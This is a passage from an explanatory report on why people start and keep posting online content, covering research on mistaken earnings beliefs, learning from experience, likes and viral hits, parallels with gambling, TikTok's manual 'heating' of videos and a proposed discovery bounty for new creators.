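The children's reasons suggest where a mistaken expectation could come from. A child who learns about the job by watching YouTube sees mostly people who have found an audience. Few young children are likely to meet someone who has another job and very few subscribers, and recognise that person as a YouTuber.

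### Do corrected beliefs change choices?

To test whether better information would change what students studied, Conlon and Patel gave some of the Ohio State students figures on the careers of graduates in different subjects. The figures significantly affected which subjects students planned to study, which classes they took and which majors they enrolled in. According to Conversable Economist, students who received the figures tended to stay undecided longer and were more likely to end up in a major other than the one they first favoured.

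The 2023 draft suggests modest effects, which were largest among students who overestimated the typical career of a risky major, meaning one where that career is rare and the alternatives pay badly. The figures increased the share of these students who moved away from their first-listed major by about 7 percentage points. Over the next two semesters, students who had overestimated their major's typical career also took about half a class fewer in that subject than those who had underestimated it, but this estimate was less certain.

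One reason for the modest effects may be that students changed their expectations about their own careers much less than their beliefs about other graduates. Would-be creators could react in the same way. Suppose Ana learns that 1 in 1,000 beginners succeed and lowers her own estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. She now values a year of posting at $1,000 instead of $2,000, but she still posts because it costs only $500.

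People may stay mistaken about their pay even when they have the correct figures. In *How Much Can You Make?*, Pires (2024) studied 454 people in the United States who drove passengers or made deliveries for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. On average, they overestimated their next week's pay by 44% and remembered their past pay as 31% higher than it was, although the apps display weekly pay in large type. Good weeks seemed to influence their memories more than bad weeks. An extra $100 in the best of the last four weeks was associated with a $57 increase in the weekly pay they recalled, compared with $26 for an extra $100 in the worst week.

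Pires showed a random half of the workers how their estimates of their hourly pay after expenses compared with their actual pay. There was reason to expect a large response, because when he replaced workers' estimates with their actual pay, 45% of them fell below the lowest pay they had said they would accept, or 17% by his most cautious calculation.

Two to five months later, workers who had learned that they were overestimating their pay were about 5 percentage points more likely to have another job. Those who were financially secure worked about three hours a week less, while those who were struggling worked slightly more. These effects were small, and none was statistically significant. Workers who had underestimated their pay reacted more strongly to the good news, which fits Pires's view that people prefer to believe they are well paid.

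The trial was too small to detect moderate effects, so it does not show that correcting beliefs is useless. Pires registered it as *Overconfidence and Biased Beliefs in Gig Economy Jobs* in September 2022, about six months after it began but before the final survey. This late registration gives less protection than usual against choosing the analysis after seeing some of the data.

Would-be creators may respond more like the students than the drivers because they have no earnings of their own to remember selectively. Personalised information can also change behaviour in other markets. In *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) found that workers and firms acted differently after learning what the other side valued, although the information corrected beliefs about preferences, not about a small chance of success.

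### What should an earnings figure include?

A platform that wanted to inform beginners would have to decide whose earnings to count. Like a feed, an average or median for people who already count as creators leaves out most of those who tried and stopped. Simoneau warns that nearly half of online content creators earn less than $15,000 a year, but a reader could infer that the rest earn at least that much, which would make posting look like an excellent bet. Yet half of the Patreon creators who relied on YouTube received $47 a month or less from their supporters.

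A better figure would cover everyone who posted a first video in a given month. The platform could report how many of them had earned $100, $1,000 and $10,000 two years later, and how many had stopped posting. It could separate people who applied for payment from those who only wanted to share a school concert. A beginner could then compare herself with people who started with the same aim.

People who sell training have a particular reason to prefer success stories. Burleigh reports that about three in ten members of Generation Z would pay to become influencers, and that Arizona State University now offers a degree in content creation. Basic academic costs for four years in Phoenix are about $143,000 for students from outside the state. The university mentions jobs such as marketing manager, with a salary of $166,000. Applicants also need to know how many graduates get such jobs, which is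 what the Ohio State students misjudged.

Under Federal Trade Commission guidance revised in 2023, advertisers in the United States who feature a customer's exceptional results should also state clearly what customers can generally expect. Someone selling a course on YouTube success, for example, would give the typical student's results alongside the star's. In the founder experiment, people who knew that the examples were one-sided still followed them, which suggests why merely warning that results vary would not be enough. The guidance covers only advertising, so a creator who posts about her first $10,000 month without selling anything does not have to mention anyone who earned less.

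## What keeps creators posting, and what makes them stop?

People who start posting because of success stories soon see their own results, most of which will probably disappoint them. In experiments, people who learn about a gamble by trying it tend to give rare outcomes less weight in their choices than people who read the odds do. That could help explain why many creators give up. Others keep posting for years, and researchers have tested whether likes and sudden popularity encourage them.

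### Reading the odds and learning by trying

In a typical experiment on learning from experience, a person sees two unlabelled buttons. For example, one pays $3 every time, and the other pays $32 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. She can practise with both as often as she likes, then chooses one for a single draw that counts. Other people read a description of the same two options and choose between them. Psychologists call the difference between the two groups' choices the description-experience gap.

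Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), illustrate it with results from a 2004 experiment:

| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after trying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $32 | Win $3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning $4 | Win $3 | 36% | 88% |
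| 10% chance of losing $32 | Lose $3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing $4 | Lose $3 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, people who tried the options acted as if the rarer outcome counted for less than it did for people who read the odds. They were less attracted by a 10% chance of $32 and less worried by a 20% chance of missing out on $4. But only about half of the people who read the odds took the long shot in the first row, so the gap between the groups can arise without a strong liking for long shots.

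Wulff and colleagues combined 80 data sets, with more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people favoured options with a good rare outcome or avoided those with a bad one, and 13.4 points when measured by how often choices matched the predictions of prospect theory. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the table. When both were risky, it almost vanished on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. The choice between posting and a steady job is closer to the case with a certain option.

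Practice draws in these experiments are free, whereas every post takes effort and might earn money. This difference may not matter much, because the gap also appeared in experiments where every draw paid out. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports that the gap in those experiments was 22.7 points when one option was certain and 7.9 when both were risky.

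The largest cause of the gap is that people stop trying the options too soon. When one option was certain, the median person pressed the buttons only 14 times. If she divided her presses equally, she tried the gamble seven times and had a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing a prize that comes up 10% of the time. If she never saw it, she would have no reason to choose the gamble, even if she remembered everything she saw. Across all the experiments in which people decided when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

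Small samples are only part of the explanation. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap among people whose experience had closely matched the true odds, in five of the six problems with enough data. One possible reason is that people give more weight to recent results, but only 10 of 21 studies found this.

### What 100 posts can reveal

Suppose each post has a 1-in-100 chance of becoming a hit, regardless of how earlier posts did. The chance that a creator has no hits in n posts is 0.99^n. Creators who post 100 times get one hit on average, but each has a 37% chance of getting none.

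| Number of posts | Chance of no hits at 1 in 100 per post | Chance of no hits at 1 in 1,000 per post |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

Even at the better odds, someone who posts once a week would need almost six years to have a 95% chance of at least one hit, and few people are likely to keep posting that long.

If people quit early when they have no success, experience misleads both those who leave and those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people each have the 1-in-100 chance of a hit on every post, and quit if their first 20 posts produce none. About 818 leave having seen a success rate of zero, and they never collect the evidence that would correct their pessimism. The other 182 have had at least one hit in 20 posts, so they have seen a success rate of at least 5%, five times the true rate, and can reasonably overestimate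 their chances.

*Hot Streaks on Social Media* (Garimella and West, 2019) found that a Twitter user's most successful tweets tend to come close together. This makes long stretches without a hit more common than they would be if each post's success were independent. If hits came in runs of three but still averaged one per 100 posts, about 72% of creators would have none in their first 100 posts, compared with 37% if hits were independent.

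Creators also differ in ability. Suppose half of them have a 0.2% chance of a hit with each post and the other half have a 1.8% chance. The average is still 1%, but 49% of creators now have no hits in 100 posts, and 83% of those belong to the weaker half. A creator who stops after 100 failures may therefore have correctly learned that her chances are low.

### Do stories draw people in and experience drive them out?

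If success stories make people too hopeful, and their own results then make them act as if success hardly matters, many people should start posting and many should soon stop. This is an inference from separate experiments with founders, dice and buttons. A direct test would follow people from before their first post until they stopped, and ask them every few months what they expected to earn.

Creators may also be very slow to correct their beliefs about large payoffs through experience. Ana thinks she has a 1-in-50 chance of earning $100,000 in a year, so she puts her chance of failing at 98%. The true chance is 99.9%. Because a failed year is almost as likely under her belief as under the truth, it should barely change her mind. If the first year seemed worthwhile to her, another one should too. The experiments suggest that many people in her position would give up anyway. But Ana also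 sees how many people watch each video, and she would learn much more from a year of tiny audiences than from the absence of one huge payoff.

The best data on how long creators last come from the virtual YouTubers whose earnings Zhao and colleagues studied. The median time between a performer's first and last stream was 24 months. Of the 1,923 performers, 1,057 stopped streaming within three years of starting. Among all those who quit, the median time was about 19 months. Some performers still active when the data ended in July 2023 will have stopped since, so the final share who quit within three years is probably higher. People who gave up after a few streams were also less likely to get a page on the fan wiki that supplied the list of performers, which would make careers look longer than they usually are.

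Performers with more viewers were slightly less likely to stop, and the link between Superchat income and staying grew stronger over time. Both findings fit the idea that people leave when they do poorly. However, performers with more paying members were at first more likely to stop, which that idea can't easily explain. These are only correlations, and people also quit because they find a job, finish school or lose a contract. The data don't include what performers expected when they started, so it is unclear whether disappointment made them leave.

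Nineteen months is also much longer than it takes to press a button 14 times. If poor results alone determined when people quit, many of these performers would probably have stopped much sooner.

### Unpredictable rewards and near misses

One popular explanation for persistence comes from research on animals. In the mid-twentieth century, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner studied rats and pigeons in boxes where pressing a lever or pecking a disc could deliver food. When food arrives after an unpredictable number of responses, which is called a variable-ratio schedule, animals tend to respond quickly and steadily. After the food stops, animals that got it only some of the time usually keep trying longer than animals that got it every time.

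The rewards from posting are somewhat like those from a slot machine. A creator cannot know which video will succeed, but she knows she has to post to have a chance. On this account, the unpredictability itself helps keep her posting.

Ordinary learning predicts much of the same behaviour. Suppose one creator normally has a hit with half of her posts and another with one post in 100. The first creator would have ten failures in a row about once in 1,000 times, so she should suspect that something has changed. The second would have ten failures in a row about 90% of the time, so she has learned almost nothing and may sensibly carry on. From persistence alone, an observer could not tell whether unpredictable rewards made posting especially compelling to the second creator or whether she simply could not distinguish a temporary run of failures from a lasting change.

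Researchers could separate habit from the expectation of more rewards with an experiment that tells people the rewards have ended. Those who were waiting for another reward would then have no reason to continue, while those acting from habit might carry on for a while.

Another idea from gambling is the near miss, a loss that may feel like almost winning, such as two cherries and then a lemon on a slot machine. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Luke Clark and colleagues, people found near misses more unpleasant than other losses, yet wanted to play more after them if they had chosen the winning symbol themselves. Wanting to play more may not lead people to play longer, however. In 2020, Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues tested whether near misses made pigeons and people respond for longer after wins had stopped, and found no such effect.

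A video that spreads through several rounds of the recommendation feed and then stalls is something like a near miss for its creator. Unlike two cherries on a slot machine, this result is informative. It shows that many strangers liked the video, so trying something similar could be a good decision. None of the studies of posting described below tested near misses, so their effect on creators is unknown.

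### Do likes make people post more?

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes the way animals respond to food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

In their model, a person chooses how long to wait between posts by balancing two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. In a simple version of this trade-off, waiting t days costs C/t in effort and R × t in missed likes, where C measures how much she minds the effort and R is the rate at which she usually earns likes. The total cost is lowest when:

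t = √(C / R)

If she starts to receive likes four times as fast, she should wait half as long. A 1% increase in the rate should shorten her wait by about 0.5%.

On Instagram, people waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when the model's estimate of their reward rate was high than when it was low. A 1% increase in the estimated rate went with a 0.34% shorter wait. Waits were also shorter at high rates on the forums, by 8% for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. The model fit about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes had no effect. The other 30% or so may not respond to likes at all.

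One weakness of these estimates is that the researchers fitted the model to the same posting times they then compared with its estimates of reward. People may also post more and receive more likes during periods when they have better material. To test whether likes affect how often people post, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

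This is good evidence that likes can speed up posting, at least for a few minutes. It provides little evidence about the effect of unpredictability, because the number of likes was equally random in both halves and only the average changed. The researchers also note that their model makes the same prediction whether rewards depend on the number of responses, as on a slot machine, or become available at particular times.

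A better test of unpredictability would keep the average reward the same across groups. One group could receive 10 likes for every post, while another received either 0 or 20 with equal probability. If the second group posted more, the average reward could not explain the difference.

Habit seems to matter as well. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that a model combining reward learning and habit explained their posting better than the alternatives, including the model from the 2021 study. People who posted more often relied somewhat more on habit and were less likely to slow down when they received fewer likes than they expected. That could help explain why some people keep posting through poor results. But the model treats any tendency to stick to a recent pace as habit,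 so it can't distinguish a creator who deliberately planned a video for every Friday from one who posted without thinking.

The largest experiment took place on Twitter. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) used data on 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter showed the tweets of a random group more often, which brought them more likes, replies and retweets. Each extra response led to an average of 0.042 more tweets, or about one more tweet for every 24 extra responses if the effect stayed constant.

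The 1% of people who reacted most strongly spent an average of 2.36 more minutes on Twitter for each extra response they received, compared with 0.12 minutes for everyone else. They tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly. An average effect may therefore be a poor guide to why the most persistent creators stay.

Paying people for popularity can reduce how much they publish. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned writers at a Kenyan news outlet to be paid either per click or per article. Those paid per click published 74% fewer articles, but each article drew about three times as many views. The writers paid per article had a direct reason to publish as much as possible, and both groups were hired writers with an editor rather than independent creators. Still, the result suggests that some creators may respond to uncertain, popularity-based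 pay by putting more work into fewer posts.

### What happens after a popular post?

Creators post more often after a sudden hit brings them far more attention than usual. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used data on two billion Reddit posts to compare people who had just had their first viral post with people whose post did not go viral. The first group's rate of posting rose by 183% over the next month. Among about 9,000 creators on TikTok, the increase was 190%.

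Those percentages are large partly because people had been posting so little. On Reddit, the average rose from about one post every 27 days to one every nine or ten, or about two extra posts a month. Srinivasan counted any Reddit post with at least 21 upvotes as viral. Upvotes beyond that made little difference, and people who got over 500 increased their posting about as much as people who got 21 to 26.

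A creator might both have a hit and post more because she has recently become more skilled or more committed. Srinivasan argues against this explanation because posting jumped just after the hit and then gradually faded, whereas growing skill should produce a steadier rise. Money is an unlikely explanation on Reddit, where most people are anonymous and unpaid, but it may have mattered on TikTok.

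He also ran an experiment in which Reddit accounts he controlled posted AI-written comments on randomly chosen people's posts. Three comments raised people's output over the next week by 15%, with each new post weighted by its upvotes. Six comments had no effect on average, perhaps because other users were more likely to vote them down or accuse the accounts of being bots.

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, found a much smaller response on Reddit. Using data on 11 million posts from 2020, they matched people who had a post in the top quarter for its community with similar people whose posts were in the bottom half. They compared how each group's behaviour changed between the two weeks before the post and the two weeks after. The successful group posted 2.24% more per day than they otherwise would have, and their later posts scored 57% higher.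 Both effects were small compared with the variation between people.

The two Reddit studies looked at different people. Lambert and colleagues included only people who had posted in the previous two weeks, while the people in Srinivasan's study mostly posted about once a month and were having their first hit. Regular posters have less room to post more and may care less about another good result.

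Encouragement is a less convincing explanation for the 57% figure. The study included only people who had not had a highly rated post in the previous two weeks. Some good writers would have qualified because they had been unlucky during that time, and their scores would then have recovered even if the upvotes had no effect. Srinivasan found no change in the average score of people's posts after a hit.

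Popularity also changes what people post. *Effect of Popularity Shocks on User Behaviour* (Gurjar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that people posted more often after a sudden rise in popularity and made their content more like the post that had caused it. For most of them, the effects faded within a few days. *The Impact of Viral Posts on Visibility and Behavior of Professionals*, a study of 17,157 scientists on Twitter, found that those who went viral tweeted more often afterwards and focused on fewer topics. These changes could be a simple response to reward or a sensible conclusion about what the audience wants.

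Because the boost from a single hit fades, it explains a busy month better than it explains years of posting. A hit could have a longer effect if it changed what a creator believed about herself. Suppose 10% of beginners are talented and have a 10% chance of a hit with each post, while the rest have a 1% chance. Among 1,000 beginners, about 10 talented people and 9 others would have a hit with their first post. A beginner who has one should raise her estimate of the chance that she is talented from 10% to 53%, but if she takes the hit as proof, she will be wrong almost half the time.

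She should lower her estimate again when later posts fail. After ten failures in a row, the chance that she is talented would be about 30%. A creator who remembers the hit and explains away the failures could keep posting much longer than her results justify. The drivers and delivery workers in Pires's study remembered their good weeks better than their bad ones, but the research on viral posts did not measure people's beliefs about their own ability.

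### Burnout and carrying on at a loss

Success can give creators reasons to stop. In Fortune's *The creator economy is headed for $500 billion* (2026), the organisational psychologist Julianna Pillemer describes interviews she and her colleagues held with 54 visual artists and musicians who had very large online followings. Many felt trapped by their audiences. An illustrator with millions of followers had come to dread making the comics that had made him popular, and a cartoonist called her audience a "chamber of despair". Some spent more and more time each day checking how their posts were performing.

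The interviews show what this kind of distress is like and how it can arise, but not how common it is among creators or whether it is rarer in other jobs. They also cover only successful creators. Someone who has posted for two years to an audience of 50 may be exhausted for different reasons. Turner and colleagues found no link between Twitter users' wellbeing and how much they relied on habit or how quickly they responded to likes, though the study measured general happiness, not burnout.

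Researchers know even less about people who keep posting at a loss. Studies of likes can show that someone continues after a disappointing response, but not whether they are losing money or giving up paid work. To identify these creators, researchers would need to know what they earned from every source, what they spent and how many hours they worked. They would also need to ask whether the creators enjoyed posting.

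Enjoyment may help keep the virtual YouTubers performing. Performers at Hololive and Nijisanji, the two largest agencies, had the longest careers, with a median of 44 months. The median was 28 months for independent performers and 21 for those at smaller agencies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some independents carry on because they like performing, while pressure to make money may wear out performers at small agencies. Small agencies may also close or drop people who wanted to continue.

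## How far does posting for views resemble gambling?

Creators who keep posting despite poor results can resemble gamblers who cannot leave a slot machine. US courts usually define gambling by three elements: a stake, chance, and a prize. Posting for money offers a prize, and chance affects who gets it, but many states count a game as gambling only if chance matters more than skill.

The stake is harder to identify, because most platforms let people post for free and creators mainly give up time. In 1954, the US Supreme Court held that people who listened at home to broadcast giveaway shows for a chance at a prize had not put up a stake, even though a larger audience helped the broadcasters sell advertising. By similar reasoning, uploading a video for free probably wouldn't count either. But people can lose a lot of time on something that isn't legally gambling, so comparing posting with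 particular games is more useful.

### Lotteries, slot machines, poker and posting

| | Lottery | Slot machine | Poker | Posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Ticket price | Money on each spin | Money in the pot | Mostly time, plus equipment |
| Known odds | Yes | Fixed, but players often cannot see them | Players can work out the odds of the cards, but not how good their opponents are | No, and the platform can change them |
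| Skill | None | Usually none | Matters a lot over many hands | Matters, but similar work can get very different results |
| Repetition | Each draw is independent | Each spin is independent | Players can learn | Creators can learn and gain followers |
| What remains after a loss | Nothing | Nothing | Experience | Experience, any new followers and the work itself |
| Who keeps the margin | The state and its retailers | The casino | Winning players, after the host's fee | The platform takes a share of what advertisers and viewers pay |

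Of the forms of gambling, posting for views is most like poker. Nobody can look up their chance of making a living at either, because it depends on how good they are and who else is competing. One difference is that a poker player can count the money she has lost, while a creator has no comparable total for the evenings she has spent posting.

Posting also differs from playing the lottery in the effect of taking a break. Someone who skips a week of the lottery has the same odds the following week. *Inside The Content Creation Casino*, a 2026 article in the trade newsletter Influence Weekly, cites one creator who said that even a week off reduces income. If that is common, creators may feel more pressure to continue than lottery players do.

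How much a creator keeps after a failed post depends on the platform. Influence Weekly cites estimates that a typical YouTube video takes 10.6 days to get half of its lifetime engagement, while a typical TikTok video gets half almost immediately. A video that starts badly on YouTube therefore has more time to recover. Followers can outlast any one video, but they are tied to a platform. *We're All Told Not to Put Our Eggs in One Basket* (Glatt, 2022) describes how many creators who had built careers on the short-video service Vine struggled to move their audiences elsewhere when it closed in 2016.

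The largest difference is where the prize money comes from. US lotteries pay out about 60% of what players spend, so players as a group must lose money. Advertisers and viewers pay creators, so creators as a group can take in more cash than they spend. YouTube's 45% cut of advertising revenue on longer videos isn't comparable to the 40% that lotteries keep, because YouTube's cut comes out of what advertisers paid, while the lottery's comes from its players. Creators as a group can still lose overall once they count the value of their time.

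### How much of a hit is luck?

Nobody can rerun the history of YouTube to see whether the same people would become famous. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, creating several histories of an artificial music market at once. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for teenagers.

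Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every world, so if a song became a hit in one and a flop in another, neither the song nor the type of audience could explain the difference.

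To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of all downloads between every pair of worlds:

unpredictability of a song = sum of the differences in its share between worlds / number of pairs of worlds

Suppose there were three worlds, and a song got 2% of downloads in the first, 4% in the second and 9% in the third. The differences between pairs of worlds are 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, so the song's unpredictability is their average, about 4.7 points. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs. The researchers averaged the results for all 48 songs.

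Some variation would occur even if people ignored each other, because no two groups have exactly the same taste. To estimate how much, the researchers randomly split the participants who saw no download counts into two groups, compared each song's share of downloads, and repeated this 1,000 times. The shares differed more between the worlds than between these groups. In all eight worlds, downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs than they were among participants who saw no counts.

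Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who could see download counts got a single list with the most popular song at the top, and success became more unequal and less predictable. Some of that change may have come from people trying whatever was at the top, regardless of what they thought of other people's taste. A recommendation feed also controls what people see first, so the second version is probably closer to a creator platform.

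Quality still mattered, though here it means a song's popularity among people who chose alone, not its artistic merit. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable shares of downloads, while songs of middling quality had the least predictable rankings.

For a creator, this suggests that better work improves the odds of a hit without guaranteeing one, and that a hit is weak evidence that the work was much better than its rivals. Someone who sees only one world can easily find reasons why the winning song had to win. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because people influence one another, so even knowing their tastes perfectly would not be enough.

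The paper also lists important differences between its experiment and real markets. According to the paper, social influence is probably stronger outside the experiment, where marketing and media attention add to it. Participants also had few songs to choose from and could take part only once. Unlike a single chart, a feed shows different videos to different people, which may leave room for more winners. A creator who posts 200 videos also has 200 chances, so luck should partly average out unless an early hit makes all her later videos more popular.

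*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants that tested whether popularity could start with a false impression. The researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, although the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. A platform that gives a video an early push may therefore create some real popularity, but it probably can't make people like anything it chooses.

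### Can software predict a hit?

Forecasts of popularity have improved since Music Lab. *Multi-modal and Metadata Capture Model for Micro Video Popularity Prediction* (2025) describes a model that combines a short video's images, sound, description and other data with information about similar videos. In a data-mining competition, the model predicted popularity more accurately than existing methods.

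Forecasts can become more accurate overall without making hits predictable. *Multi-Modal Video Feature Extraction for Popularity Prediction* (2025) describes a model that uses a creator's follower count as well as the video itself. Such a model can do well by learning that large accounts usually get more views, but that doesn't help a creator who wants to know which of her own ideas will succeed.

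The usual measures of accuracy can also hide missed hits. The second model's designers judged it by its average percentage error. Predicting 100 views for a video that gets a million is an error of just under 100%, while predicting 1,000 views for a video that gets 100 is an error of 900%. A model can therefore score well by making low predictions and missing nearly every hit.

A more useful test for creators would have a model rank several unpublished videos by the same person, then check how often the top-ranked video did best. Chance events after publication, such as who sees the video first, would limit even a model that passed this test.

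### Why a few large rewards may suit a platform

Casinos choose their prizes to make a profit, and a platform may also benefit when a few people win a lot. Influence Weekly argues that feeds need more new material than any company could afford to commission. Platforms therefore let anyone post and reward them mainly with exposure, most of which goes to a few videos.

If 1,000 people each spend 40 hours posting, and their time is worth $10 an hour, they put in $400,000 worth of time. If one of them earns $100,000 and the rest earn nothing, that is four times what they receive as a group. Most of their posts attract few viewers, so the platform would never have paid $400,000 for them. The platform benefits because it can search through the work of 1,000 people for something popular and pay only the one who succeeds, whereas a film studio also has to pay for its flops.

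A big winner may also attract more creators. News of someone earning $100,000 can spread widely, while 1,000 people earning $100 each would be unlikely to make the news. This effect is plausible because people respond strongly to lottery jackpots and shops that sold winning tickets make extra sales, though neither pattern has been tested among creators.

A platform can gain only so much from this. Every view that goes to a dull video could have gone to a better one, and a bored viewer may close the app, although Influence Weekly describes exposure as a currency that platforms can create for free. Good creators may also leave if their income is too uncertain, which could explain why Meta guarantees pay to some established ones. Jackpots can also arise without a platform designing them. In the Music Lab experiment, success became very unequal just because people could see what others had downloaded.

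### TikTok's heating button

TikTok staff have sometimes chosen winners by hand. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* reported that employees could push a video into users' feeds until it reached a chosen number of views, a practice they called "heating". The report was based on internal documents and interviews with six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance.

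According to one of the documents, heated videos accounted for about 1 to 2% of daily video views. A TikTok spokesperson told Forbes that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in users' main feeds, and the company repeated the figure in Fox 5 New York's *TikTok admits employees bypass algorithm to promote some videos*.

The first figure is a share of views and the second appears to be a share of videos, so both could be true. If 10 million videos get a billion views in a day, they average 100 views each. If staff heat 0.002% of the videos, they heat 200. If those 200 get 1% to 2% of all views, they average 50,000 to 100,000 each. Together, the two figures would mean that a heated video got, on average, 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video.

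This calculation assumes that both figures cover the same places and dates, but they may not. The spokesperson was describing content that US staff approved for promotion in the United States, while the document may have covered more countries. "Videos in For You feeds" is also ambiguous. If it meant every appearance of a video in a feed, the company's figure would also be a share of views, and the two figures would be hard to reconcile.

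The internal documents listed several purposes for heating, including attracting influencers, promoting varied content and helping good videos that the software had missed. Forbes' sources said TikTok had often used heating to win over influencers and brands by raising their view counts. Some employees broke the rules by heating their own accounts or those of people they knew, which in one case brought an account more than three million views. Viewers could not tell which videos staff had heated, because TikTok did not label them.

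It is unclear how much heating happens now. In 2023, TikTok said that under a security agreement it was then negotiating, only vetted US staff would be able to heat videos in the country, and outside monitors could audit them. CBS News reported that the US Justice Department still described heating as a known practice in a 2024 court brief. A new joint venture took over the US service on 22 January 2026, according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). Whether the new company follows the rules TikTok described in 2023 is not public.

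TikTok's published guide to its recommendation system explains how software selects and ranks videos but does not mention manual promotion, known as heating. In a letter his office published, Senator Markey asked the new company for details of how it runs the algorithm. TikTok does not appear to have released a newer figure for heating, so the 2023 numbers are not reliable evidence about the app today.

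### The fairground prize

The day after Forbes' report, the writer Cory Doctorow compared heating to a rigged fairground game in *Tiktok's enshittification*, on Pluralistic. Players throw balls into a basket to win a giant teddy bear, but the operator has a hidden switch that makes the balls bounce out. The operator occasionally lets someone win because the winner will carry the bear around all day, and other visitors will see it and pay to play.

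In Doctorow's view, TikTok gave performers and media companies free views so that they would commit to the platform and encourage others to join. He predicted that TikTok would withdraw the views once they depended on the platform. He also suggested that creators who spend hours trying to work out a platform's rules may be looking for a logic that does not exist, because the platform can change which creators succeed to suit its priorities.

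Forbes' reporting supports part of this argument, since its sources said that TikTok used heating to court influencers. But it does not show that staff picked winners to tempt ordinary beginners. One internal document suggests they aimed instead to help mid-sized accounts grow and make the feed more varied, which would mean many medium-sized prizes rather than one enormous one.

The fairground game is also more tightly controlled than TikTok was. The operator decides whether anyone wins the bear, whereas 98 to 99% of TikTok views went to videos that staff had not heated, if the internal estimate was right. Heating could still have produced a larger share of the biggest hits than of all views. Showing intent would require evidence such as an internal plan to choose winners because their success would make other people start posting.

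Visible winners can give beginners false hope even if nobody intends it, so claims about the effect on beginners and about the company's motives need separate evidence.

### How a discovery bounty would work

Platforms also have a good reason to show unknown people's videos, because a feed that showed only proven videos would never find new ones. Reuters' *What is so special about TikTok's algorithm?* describes *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), which studied 347 TikTok users and five automated accounts and found that 30 to 50% of recommended videos matched users' known interests. The researchers thought TikTok might be showing many of the others to learn what people liked or to keep them watching.

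Those other videos did not necessarily come from beginners. The figures may also be out of date, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that studies of this kind are hard to reproduce and that their results do not stay valid for long. Any platform benefits from some exploration, so an unexpected burst of views for a newcomer is not a sign of manipulation.

A platform could make this exploration less like a game of chance. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* explains why too little early exposure discourages effort and proposes a remedy. The platform would guarantee each newcomer a fixed number of test views and publish the response rate needed to pass. Anyone who passed would get a larger audience and a one-time payment (a "discovery bounty").

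The number of test viewers determines how much the result depends on luck. Suppose a video passes the platform's test if at least 30% of test viewers finish it. The table shows the chance of passing for videos that 20%, 30% or 40% of all viewers would finish.

| Test viewers | Needed to pass | Chance if 20% would finish | Chance if 30% would finish | Chance if 40% would finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
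| 5 | 2 | 26% | 47% | 66% |
| 20 | 6 | 20% | 58% | 87% |
| 100 | 30 | 1% | 54% | 99% |

When a platform tests videos on five viewers each, weak ones often pass and strong ones often fail. With 100 viewers, luck determines the result only for videos near the cutoff. But larger tests also make viewers sit through more weak videos, which is bad for the platform.

In the model, a creator chooses how good to make her work before she posts it. If each completed view brings in one unit of revenue, her expected payoff is:

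αμ(q + H × P) + B × P − c

Here μ is the share of viewers who would finish the video, q is the number of test views and P is the chance of passing. H is the number of extra views she gets if she passes, α is her share of the revenue, B is the bounty and c is the cost of her effort. Better work raises both μ and P, but it also raises c.

Suppose the test has 20 viewers, passing it brings 100,000 more views, and each completed view brings in one cent, of which the creator receives 55%. If she spent $100 worth of time on editing, the completion rate would rise from 20% to 30% and expected revenue from about $39 to $175. Her share of that $136 gain is only $75, which is less than the value of the time she would spend.

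A $70 bounty changes her decision. Editing raises her chance of passing by about 39 percentage points, so it adds $27 to her expected bounty and brings her total gain to $102. The bounty costs the platform about $41 per newcomer on average, but the platform's share of revenue rises by $61.

In the model, a larger bounty could align the creator's interests with the total value of the work by making her gain from better work equal to the whole $136. In this example, the bounty would have to be about $158, costing the platform $92 on average. That is more than the platform gains, so a company interested only in profit would offer less.

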